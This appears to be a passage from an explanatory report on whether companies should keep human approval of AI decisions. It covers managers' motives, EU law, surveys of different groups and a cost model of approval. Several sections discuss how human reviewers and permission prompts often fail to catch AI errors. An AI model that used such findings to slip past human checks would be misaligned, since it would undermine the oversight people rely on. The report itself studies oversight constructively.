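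How a company describes a decision may also affect whether managers keep it. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, a *Management Science* paper on loss aversion, found that reframing a task could make people less reluctant to delegate it to AI. In Hüholt's student experiment, however, framing made no significant difference. Delegation to AI was 17.7% when participants chose who received a donation and 16.2% when they chose which of two donations to destroy.

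### What European law requires

Some managers may keep approval because they believe the law demands it. For decisions about individual people in the EU, they are partly right.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

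The EU's data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be meaningful, so the person checking a decision needs the authority and competence to change it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. An HR manager who clicks "approve" on every rejection the software proposes may therefore not satisfy Article 22.

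The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems used to recruit, monitor, evaluate, promote and dismiss staff, and to allocate tasks. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

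Neither article explicitly requires a person to approve each employment decision before it takes effect. An effective veto could satisfy the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR gives employers a stronger reason to involve a person beforehand. An employer that uses software to reject applicants may have to comply with both laws.

The AI Act's oversight duties for employment systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by that date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Before the amendment passed, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares (2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*) that hiring software sold before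 the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to employers.

Legal duties could explain some of managers' greater reluctance in HR, but they explain the drop in finance poorly. The GDPR's Article 22 protects people, not supplier companies, and paying invoices is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Gieselmann and colleagues' participants also answered before February 2025, well before the AI Act's oversight duties were due to apply. Some may still have thought of the GDPR, or assumed that a system with no human approval would get the company into trouble.

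Workplace agreements can also require human involvement. In Germany, elected works councils represent employees in negotiations with employers. In *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed companies with works councils and found specialised AI agreements in four of 385 in 2024 and 31 of 440 in 2025. Works council members were somewhat more likely than managers to expect that AI would reduce employees' freedom to make decisions. If an agreement required a person to decide on every applicant, a department head would have to keep the approval step even if she wanted to remove it.

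### Pressure to follow the software

Managers who want to approve AI decisions themselves don't always like it when their staff overrule AI recommendations. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, a decision-maker received an AI recommendation and either followed it or relied on their own judgement. Another participant, acting as the manager, then set the decision-maker's bonus. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the recommendation, even when their decision turned out better.

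Kremer's summary in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024) adds that the managers knew such overrides tended to be in their own interest. The decision-makers responded by underusing what they knew. Neither account gives the size of the penalty, so it is hard to judge how much this would matter in a company.

This seems to contradict the finding that evaluators penalise reliance on AI, but the evaluators had different tasks. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, they were predicting how well a worker would do, so heavy use of AI could look like a lack of skill. Kremer's managers were rewarding a particular decision, and following the recommendation may have seemed easier to defend. Someone who approves AI decisions at work may be judged both ways, by a boss assessing her skill and by a boss investigating a mistake.

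Bail judges may face a similar incentive. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares judges' decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. The paper attributes this to the protection from blame that a recommendation gives judges if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Managers can also have a practical reason to want staff to follow the software. Those Lee and colleagues interviewed knew that one person's deviation could disrupt other people's work.

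An approval step is worth less to a manager who expects trouble whenever she uses it. She might even prefer software that decides alone, because nobody could then accuse her of overriding it. A manager who insists on approving AI decisions herself but penalises subordinates for overriding AI can't be motivated only by a belief that human judgement improves the result. She may be protecting her authority, or think her own judgement is better than theirs.

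### Which motives depend on prior approval?

The motives differ in where they would lower acceptance, and also in what would restore it.

| Motive | Where acceptance should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability without control | When approval ends, if the manager still answers for the result | Making someone else answer for it, or a veto she has time to use |
| Formal authority | When approval ends | Giving her back the right to decide |
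| Real authority | Gradually, as software takes over information and analysis | Time and information to check its work |
| Showing skill | When approval ends | A veto, since she can still override |
| Fear of job losses | At every level, and more as AI does more of the work | Credible promises about jobs |
| Dislike of risk | When approval ends, if nothing else would catch a large mistake | Spending limits or reversible decisions |
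| Legal duties | When approval ends, mainly for decisions about individuals | Meaningful human involvement in those decisions |
| Fear of blame for overriding AI | Nowhere, and acceptance may rise when approval ends | Not needed |

Accountability without control, formal authority and the wish to show skill all predict that managers' acceptance of AI will drop specifically when it no longer needs prior approval. Dislike of risk predicts this drop only if approval is the last safeguard, and legal duties predict it mainly in HR. Concern about jobs has the most direct experimental support among managers, but it predicts lower acceptance of AI in general. Support for the motives that predict a drop at that point comes from theory, from people who weren't managers, or from experiments that never removed the approval step.

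## How much workplace automation do different groups accept?

Managers are less accepting of AI when it no longer needs approval, but workers, AI experts and the public may accept different levels of automation. Managers may also answer differently when they imagine AI making decisions about them.

Most of the evidence on how these groups compare comes from surveys. Few of the surveys mention prior human approval, and they rarely ask the same question, so their percentages are hard to interpret without the question wording.

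### Workers and AI experts

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. They collected the answers between January and May 2025 through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. Each worker rated only tasks from their own occupation that they said they knew. People do all of these tasks on a computer, such as a credit analyst's assessment of a borrower's finances.

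Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do so completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3 on 46.1% of all tasks, but on only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. Workers also wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed and of tasks where they feared for their jobs, though both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22).

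The other question was "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively. Its five answers make up the Human Agency Scale. The scale refers to AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out a task by themselves using other software.

- H1: the agent does the whole task itself.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
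- H3: the human and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent can't complete the task without human input.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

A higher number on the scale means more human involvement and less automation. The scale measures how much the person contributes, not who has the final say. A finance manager who glances at a list of payments and clicks "approve" contributes little, perhaps H2, yet no payment goes out without her approval. A clerk who spends all day correcting badly scanned invoices contributes a lot, perhaps H4, even if the software then pays the invoices without asking anyone. A worker's answer therefore doesn't show whether they want prior approval.

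Equal partnership (H3) was the dominant level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). This is a share of occupations, not workers. Shao and colleagues assigned each task the level that got the most votes from its workers, then took the most common level among an occupation's tasks as the dominant one. An occupation with four tasks at H3, three at H2 and three at H4 would therefore count as H3, although its workers preferred another level for six of the ten tasks. Editors were the only occupation in which H5 was dominant.

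The researchers also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks on the same scale, based on what AI could do at the time. At least two experts rated each task. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks and the same level on 26.9%, which leaves 25.6% where workers chose a lower level.

These comparisons are noisy. Two people choosing at random from five levels would match 20% of the time, which isn't far below 26.9%. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But noise alone wouldn't favour one side almost two to one, so the direction of the gap is more believable than any single mismatch. The 47.5% measures how often the groups differed but not by how much, since a task that workers put at H3 and experts at H2 counts the same as one they put at H5 and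 H1.

Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration a task would need, but they describe the answers as the level of agency workers want. A clerk who thinks the software misreads one invoice in ten will say that the task needs considerable collaboration, even if she would rather not handle invoices at all. An expert who thinks it misreads one in a thousand will say that it needs hardly any. Their only disagreement may be about how accurate the software is.

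The workers' spoken comments give this reading some support. When the researchers asked how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fear, concern or other negative feelings. Of these workers, 45% (about 13% of all the workers) doubted the AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% (about 6% of all) feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% (about 5% of all) said that AI lacked human qualities, a category that included wanting to keep agency over decisions. Doubts about performance were therefore much more common than complaints about lost control, at least among the concerns workers thought to mention.

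In a smaller study, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026), 202 US workers answered nearly the same two questions, giving 620 ratings of 171 tasks. They also rated how pointless each task felt, using statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task's pointlessness rating was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale, and the collaboration they thought it needed was 0.22 points lower. For the most pointless tasks, they preferred AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about whether it could explain itself.

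Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that feel meaningless to workers can still serve important purposes. One of their examples of a task that scores high for pointlessness is processing loan applications. The decision matters a great deal to the applicant, who may strongly object to a fast system that explains nothing. The results show which tasks workers would gladly give up, but they aren't a good guide to where a person's approval protects other people.

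### Managers, executives and IT leaders

In Gieselmann and colleagues' vignette experiments, managers, as potential buyers, judged specific tools. Surveys more often measure managers' general comfort with AI, and the companies that pay for these surveys may sell AI.

Hanover Research surveyed 2,950 full-time decision-makers and leaders of software projects worldwide in May and June 2025 for Workday (2025), which sells personnel and finance software, including AI agents. Workday's press release calls the respondents "employees" and "workers". Of these respondents, 75% were comfortable teaming up with AI agents, 30% were comfortable with an agent managing them, and 24% were comfortable with agents "operating in the background without human knowledge". Security Management's *You're Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* reports that 40% of respondents to the same survey were comfortable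 with AI making critical financial decisions.

Security Management also rewords the 24% as comfort with agents working without "direct human oversight", a much broader idea. A manager who would let the invoice software pay without her approval, provided she could read a log of the payments, might easily have said she was uncomfortable with agents working in secret. The 24% therefore probably understates how many would give up prior approval. The 40% is closer to the invoice example, but respondents could still have imagined a human signing off on the "critical financial decisions".

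Acceptance also varies widely between countries, which global averages don't show. In Singapore, 83% of respondents were comfortable working with AI agents, but only 8% were comfortable having one as their manager, according to Workday's *Sharp Contrast Revealed* (2025).

One question in the other large survey comes close to the decision-making boundary. CIO Dive, a news site for IT executives, reports that Sapio Research and TeamViewer, which sells remote-access software, surveyed 4,200 managers and employees in spring 2026. Only 11% were comfortable with AI taking actions that they had not reviewed and approved. Consistent with this, TeamViewer's *Path to the Autonomous Workplace* reports that 61% preferred AI to take no independent action, while 35% were ready to let it act more autonomously. Of that 35%, 71% were comfortable only with AI handling defined tasks, which leaves about 10%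 of all respondents open to more.

Yet 70% were comfortable with AI acting autonomously as long as they could step in when needed. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 31% (61 + 70 − 100) preferred that AI not act independently but were comfortable with it doing so under that condition. These answers can be consistent, because people can be comfortable with something that isn't their first choice, and the second question also included the ability to step in. A company could use the same survey to argue for opposite policies by quoting only the 61% or only the 70%.

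TeamViewer found that 99% of IT leaders would be comfortable delegating at least one task to AI. This is very weak evidence of how much automation they accept, because only a leader who refused AI for every task in the department would have disagreed.

TeamViewer concludes that people reject "invisible autonomy" rather than autonomy itself, which suits a company whose software lets people view and control machines remotely. Workday similarly benefits if companies decide they need a platform to manage their AI agents. Both firms chose the questions and headlines, though the figures may still be accurate.

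Managers were generally more comfortable with AI than employees were and more willing to delegate work to it, according to CIO Dive's account of the TeamViewer survey. The account doesn't give the size of the gap.

Independent data comparing managers and workers is limited. INFORMS's *The AI Divide at Work* (2026) reports a pilot survey in the US and Hungary, in which 49% of respondents were workers and 51% were managers and executives. They were recruited through an executive education database and a university's alumni, students and corporate contacts. That sample is adequate for testing a questionnaire, but it can't show how managers and workers differ in general. The article concludes that employees want to be able to override AI recommendations. It also cites an earlier survey in which 72% of employers, but only 53% of workers, said that employees had at least adequate AI training. That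 finding concerns training rather than autonomy, but it shows why managers' answers can't stand in for those of their staff. The experiment in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* is independent and much larger, but all its participants were managers.

Surveys of leaders also tend not to separate what leaders want from what they expect. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of 501 US business and IT leaders. Of these, 61% expected most of their organisations' agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them, but 70% said their organisations could not yet adequately trust and govern agents. CIO Dive reports that in a June survey by Kyndryl, an IT services company, more than four-fifths of leaders expected autonomous agents to make decisions with material business impact within a year, while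 only a quarter completely trusted their AI systems. A leader can expect autonomous agents because competitors are adopting them and still be uneasy about it.

Technical teams' practices may be more informative than their expectations. Meyers describes a 2026 survey with 1,053 responses from people who build AI systems. Among teams that used agents, 90% let them write data, but 65% did so only with a human in the loop and 25% gave them full autonomy. The 25% is close to the 26% of Microsoft developers' answers that accepted AI acting without prior approval, although writing data can mean anything from saving a note to changing a customer's account.

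### The public

For their October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults which jobs they would let AI take over. Each participant rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was at the time and then imagining AI that did the job better than people at a lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

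This suggests that much of the public's resistance is about performance, since support nearly doubled even though the second description gave no one more control over the AI. The improved AI was also cheaper, so the survey can't separate the effect of better work from that of lower cost.

Participants rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was. Friis and Riley measured this with a scale of moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. They also identified jobs where AI is capable but people object to it, such as fraud examiner. Someone who objects to AI replacing a fraud examiner may accept fraud scores in invoice software, because a person can still look into the suspicious cases.

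Being supervised by AI is far less popular than using it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 randomly selected US adults, conducted from 19 to 23 March 2026. When asked whether they would take a job "where your direct supervisor was an AI program" that assigned their tasks and set their schedule, 15% were willing and 80% were unwilling (margin of error ±3.3 percentage points).

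In the same poll, 81% said that if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, they would prefer to rely on both, while 14% would prefer a human alone and 3% AI alone. Somebody who cared only about accuracy could reasonably choose the combination, because a tool can be more accurate than a person and still miss things that the person would catch. These answers therefore don't show whether people want a human there for reasons unrelated to mistakes.

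*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They were more familiar with AI than most of the public. All had used it, 54% used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude toward AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 35% were excited about AI and 27% said they had never used AI tools.

Even these keen users were cautious about using AI at work. Participants saw one scenario from each of nine areas of life and chose how much of the task they would want AI to do, from none to all of it. For workplace tasks, 11.1% of answers were "the entire amount", compared with 25.3% for communication and 21.1% for travel. The average workplace answer was 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 4, close to "a moderate amount". Across all nine areas, participants trusted a team of a human and an AI about as much as a human alone (3.43 and 3.41 out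 of 5), but they trusted an AI alone less (3.02).

The researchers call people's wish to delegate work but keep the final say "bounded autonomy", though their evidence for it is weaker than the term suggests. They asked people who would accept at least a little AI to describe how it should do the task, then sorted the 2,156 usable answers. In 48.0% of them, people wanted AI to carry out the task, and in 66.2% they wanted help or collaboration, with some wanting both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. Many of the quoted answers are only a few words long, so people may have assumed human approval without mentioning it, and the 8.8% is best treated as a minimum.

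### The answers side by side

| Source | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 1,500 US workers, January to May 2025 | Collaboration that their own tasks would need | Equal partnership dominant in 47 of 104 occupations |
| Shao and colleagues | 52 AI experts, 2025 | Collaboration that the same tasks would need | Less than workers said on 47.5% of tasks |
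| Ghia and colleagues | 202 US workers, study from June 2026 | Handing their own tasks to AI | More desire to do so if the task felt pointless |
| Workday | 2,950 decision-makers and software leaders, May and June 2025 | Agents as colleagues, as managers, or working without human knowledge | 75%, 30% and 24% comfortable |
| TeamViewer | 4,200 managers and employees, spring 2026 | AI acting independently | 61% prefer none, 70% comfortable if they can step in |
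| Harvard Business School AI Institute | 2,357 US adults, paper from October 2025 | AI taking over various occupations | Support for 30% of occupations, or 58% with better and cheaper AI |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | A job with an AI supervisor | 15% willing |
| *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* | 289 US adults with AI experience, April to July 2026 | Share of a workplace task to hand over | 11.1% of answers "the entire amount" |

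We can't safely conclude from the table that decision-makers are twice as open to an AI boss as the public (30% against 15%), or that workers are more open to AI than either group, though a quick reading suggests both.

### Differences that come from the wording

It is easier to be "comfortable" with an AI manager than "willing" to take a job under one. Quinnipiac also specified that the AI would assign tasks and set schedules. Workday surveyed people in many countries, and the 8% in Singapore shows how much the result can vary by country. The gap between 30% and 15% may therefore have nothing to do with being a manager.

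Measured acceptance also depends on which answers a survey offers. In a newsletter poll that Meyers reports, 85.4% of respondents would not work for an AI boss, 13.4% might if there were human oversight and a right of appeal, and 1.3% would judge the boss by its results. About nine in ten of those open to the idea chose the version with safeguards, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown. The poll was voluntary, and Meyers warns that it isn't representative, so it is useful only as an example of what an extra answer option can reveal.

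Medical questions show the same problem with more at stake. The Quinnipiac poll offered "a combination of both AI and a human" without saying who would go first or decide, and 81% chose it. Meyers also describes an April 2026 study in *JMIR Formative Research* that asked about each order separately. Only 7.8% preferred that AI make the diagnosis first and a physician then review it, 26.7% preferred a physician first with AI as a second opinion, and 62.8% most trusted the physician alone. The samples and the assumptions about accuracy differed, but the order of the steps probably also affected the answers. Having a physician review an AI diagnosis is close to prior approval, and it was the least popular of the three options. Some people apparently want a human to do the work as well as approve it.

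Questions that look identical can also measure different things. Shao and colleagues asked how much workers wanted AI to do the whole task, so "moderately" describes how strongly they wanted it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the question was how much of the task AI should do, so "a moderate amount" means roughly half of the work. A clerk who is lukewarm about automation would choose the middle of the first scale, and a clerk who wants to split the invoices evenly with the software would choose the middle of the second.

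The second of these surveys is also evidence against interpreting collaboration ratings as preferences. Its participants rated how much collaboration a task would need and how much of the task they wanted to automate. After adjustment for trust and other factors, the two ratings were almost unrelated (0.012 points more automation per point of collaboration, p = 0.554). People can expect to work closely with an AI and still want it to do most of the task.

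### Counting people, tasks or occupations

The percentages in the table are also shares of different things. Quinnipiac University's 15% refers to people, the 47.5% to tasks, and the 58% to occupations. Every task counts equally in the 47.5%, whether it takes ten minutes a month or most of the working day.

Counts of occupations can also exaggerate a change of opinion. Suppose a survey counts a job as supported when more than half of people would automate it. If support for automating 28 out of 100 jobs rises from 48% to 52%, the share of supported jobs rises by 28 percentage points, although only 4 people in 100 have changed their minds about each of those jobs. The rise from 30% to 58% that Friis and Riley report may reflect a much larger shift, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

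Workers favoured equal partnership with AI in 45.2% of occupations, while 61% of people in the TeamViewer survey preferred that AI take no independent action. These findings don't conflict, because an equal partner doesn't have to act without permission, so the same person could hold both preferences.

### Using AI and being subject to it

The drop from 75% to 30% in the Workday survey is more trustworthy than most comparisons between surveys because the same people answered both questions, so differences in seniority or other sample characteristics can't explain it. Most of these decision-makers were happy to have AI agents as colleagues, but most did not want one above them.

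The Quinnipiac poll also suggests that people who find AI useful as a tool don't want it as their supervisor. White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs (49% against 18%) and to expect it to do more good than harm in their daily lives (43% against 32%). But they were no more willing to have an AI supervisor (11% against 16%). That last gap could be due to chance, since the poll included only 800 employed adults.

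Respondents' relationship to the AI also varies. Friis and Riley's participants mostly judged other people's jobs, as a customer or a parent might. A parent might reject an AI childcare worker out of concern for their child, while a childcare worker might do so out of concern for their income. The workers in Shao and colleagues' survey judged their own tasks, and the managers in the vignette experiments judged software that would mostly affect others.

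Being managed by AI can have some appeal, though. Meyers describes three experiments in China, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, in which participants were more willing to voice honest opinions to an algorithmic leader than to a human one. The researchers linked this to a sense of fairness and psychological safety. The advantage appeared for tasks such as evaluating performance but disappeared for emotional ones. Being willing to speak freely to an algorithm doesn't necessarily mean being willing to work for one.

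Workers' doubts may also be about who benefits. In an August 2026 poll by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling company Ipsos, which Meyers also cites, about two-thirds of workers expected AI at work to make their jobs worse, through job losses or more pressure, and 51% thought the benefits would go mostly or entirely to owners and executives. Managers could see less risk in the same software because they are less likely to be harmed by it.

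These percentages don't capture a possible difference in control between managers and employees. According to CIO Dive, employees in the TeamViewer survey felt more at personal risk from autonomous systems because they had no control over how and when the company introduced them. A finance manager who gives up her approval step has at least chosen to do so, and she can probably ask for it back. Her clerk may arrive at work to find that the software now pays the invoices, and may feel a greater loss of control despite never having had the power to approve them.

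## Does prior human approval make decisions better?

The finance manager would probably defend her approval step by pointing to the wrong payments it stops. To judge that defence, we need to know how many it stops, how many correct payments it delays, and how much of her time it takes.

### What an approval step is worth

Suppose invoice software gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company an amount *L*. Without human approval, the expected loss per decision is *p·L*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of the errors reduces this loss to *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* but adds two costs. She wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, at a cost of *M* each, and her time costs *c* per decision.

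Subtracting the expected cost with approval from the expected cost without it gives the value of prior approval per decision:

*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·M* − *c*

The following figures are invented. Wrong payments cost €5,000 each, and the manager catches half of them. She also stops 2% of the correct payments, and each of these mistakes costs €1,000 because the supplier holds back a delivery. Checking an invoice costs €30 of her time.

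| Per payment | Software wrong 4% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Losses she prevents | €100.00 | €25.00 |
| Cost of stopping correct payments | €19.20 | €19.80 |
| Cost of her time | €30.00 | €30.00 |
| Value of approval | +€50.80 | −€24.80 |

Approval breaks even when the software's error rate is about 2%. The company pays for the manager's time on every invoice but benefits only when an invoice is wrong, so the same manager, checking with the same care, can save money with one version of the software and lose it with a more accurate one. To justify the step, she has to catch about a quarter of the mistakes if the error rate is 4%, and 99.6% of them if it is 1%.

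The managers in the vignette experiments had to guess all of these quantities. They could easily have overestimated how many errors they would catch, because managers rarely hear about the errors they miss.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

In the Alex-3 experiment, which presented an AI as a team member, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with people who review documents as part of their jobs. The researchers surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers. About a week later, 857 of them returned to check job descriptions or budget documents in which the researchers had planted errors. The managers had 20 minutes for up to five documents. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

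Managers who read that an AI tool had written the drafts caught 41% of the errors on average. About 30% of the things they flagged weren't errors.

Calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool significantly changed managers' checking only in companies that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, where 23% of the managers surveyed worked. In this group, the label lowered the error-catching score by 16%, from 0.44 to 0.37. The score combines the share of errors caught, which fell from 37% to about 30%, with the share of flags that were right. Requests for another reviewer rose by 44%, from 50% to 72%, even though managers were penalised for asking after they had caught most of the errors.

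In the invoice example, a drop of seven percentage points in the share of errors caught would cost €14 per payment at a 4% error rate, not counting the extra reviewers' time. But the result comes from a small subgroup, probably about 60 managers for each description of the author. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

Wiles's explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* is that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but might come to blame the spreadsheet if they started calling it Steve.

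Catching 41% of the errors looks fairly good compared with other recent results. Many of these show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

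Reviewers may also fail to notice that a system has become worse. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers cut in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had deteriorated, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Some physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which is often suggested as a way to keep reviewers alert. In the last stage they did worse than those who saw the AI's answer first (52% against 65%). Langer and colleagues' participants were more satisfied when they chose an applicant first, but satisfaction evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy. The heart-sound trial was a laboratory task, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

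Reviewing one action after another seems especially hard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent, which ask the user to approve commands before the agent runs them. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid professional testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

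Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant can make them worse at catching an AI's mistakes. In *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, Illingworth (2026) reports a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers. People working alone caught 36.7% of the wrong answers, while people with an AI assistant caught 20.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the assistant helped people when the original answer was right. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore not notice that its reviewers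 were catching fewer mistakes.

AI assistance can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. People using it were 6% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. In the formula, a tool like this raises *d* and lowers *c*.

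### Why reviewers miss errors

Effort is part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A manager who bought the invoice software out of enthusiasm for AI may therefore be less likely to correct its mistakes.

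Skipping checks can also be rational. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a model in which workers bear the effort of checking but their institution judges them by outcomes. Even unbiased workers may then check less than the institution would want, and a tiny difference in how well two people can check may lead one to verify carefully and the other to delegate almost everything. Targets that reward people for the volume of work they get through also give them a reason to skip checks, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing such targets.

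Reviewers also differ in ability. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports research on facial recognition, where a person often reviews a match before anyone acts on it. People vary widely in how well they tell faces apart, so the value of this review depends on who does it.

Much of the evidence may understate how well people check AI decisions in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the tasks. Experts can still show automation bias, as the radiologists did, but ten years of approving invoices should help the finance manager spot an odd one.

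The table puts several of these catch rates into the invoice example and keeps the other invented figures the same.

| Source | Who was checking | Errors caught | Software error rate at which approval breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Finance manager | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 2.2% |
| Wiles and colleagues | Managers who thought an AI tool wrote the drafts | 41% | 2.4% |
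| Illingworth | People without AI help | 36.7% | 2.7% |
| Illingworth | People with AI help | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| Anthropic | Paid testers approving commands | 13.6% | 7.1% |

Nobody in these studies was checking invoices, so the last column only shows how much the result depends on *d*. Software that is wrong 4% of the time needs an approver at the finance manager's assumed catch rate, but at the paid testers' catch rate, approval would lose €22 per payment.

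The formula also treats *p* and *d* as independent, which they probably aren't. A reviewer who hasn't seen a wrong payment in months may stop looking. More accurate software would then reduce the value of approval both by leaving fewer errors to catch and by making the reviewer less likely to catch them.

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, blocking the resulting actions, and checking whether reviewers detect the errors. It also suggests tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If approval is a formality, the system is more autonomous in practice than company policy states. For example, an invoice system classified as level 3 on the five-level scale could be operating at level 4 or 5.

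### When checking makes decisions worse

Reviewers can also change decisions that were fine. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants chose between estimates from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. The chosen estimate was final for one group, while the other group could change it first. The second arrangement resembles an approval step, except that reviewers could also edit the proposal.

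Being able to change the algorithm's estimates raised the share of choices in its favour by 7 percentage points, from 66%. It also made participants more confident in their predictions (48 against 41 out of 100). But it made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for estimates that nobody could change.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply approving them all. But they adjusted the least accurate quarter of estimates less often than the rest (60% versus 64%) and made smaller corrections to them. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed to act as an "emergency brake".

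The loss of accuracy was only about 3%, and the reviewers had little chance to do better because they had the same information about each pupil as the algorithm and received no feedback. A finance manager, by contrast, may know something the system doesn't, such as that a supplier went bankrupt last week. Still, the experiment shows that acceptance and accuracy can move in opposite directions. The participants may have been willing to give up some accuracy for oversight, or they may not have realised that they were making the predictions worse.

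Research on judges supports the idea that private knowledge matters. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations. It finds that some of them do better than the algorithm, apparently because they use information the algorithm lacks, while others do worse.

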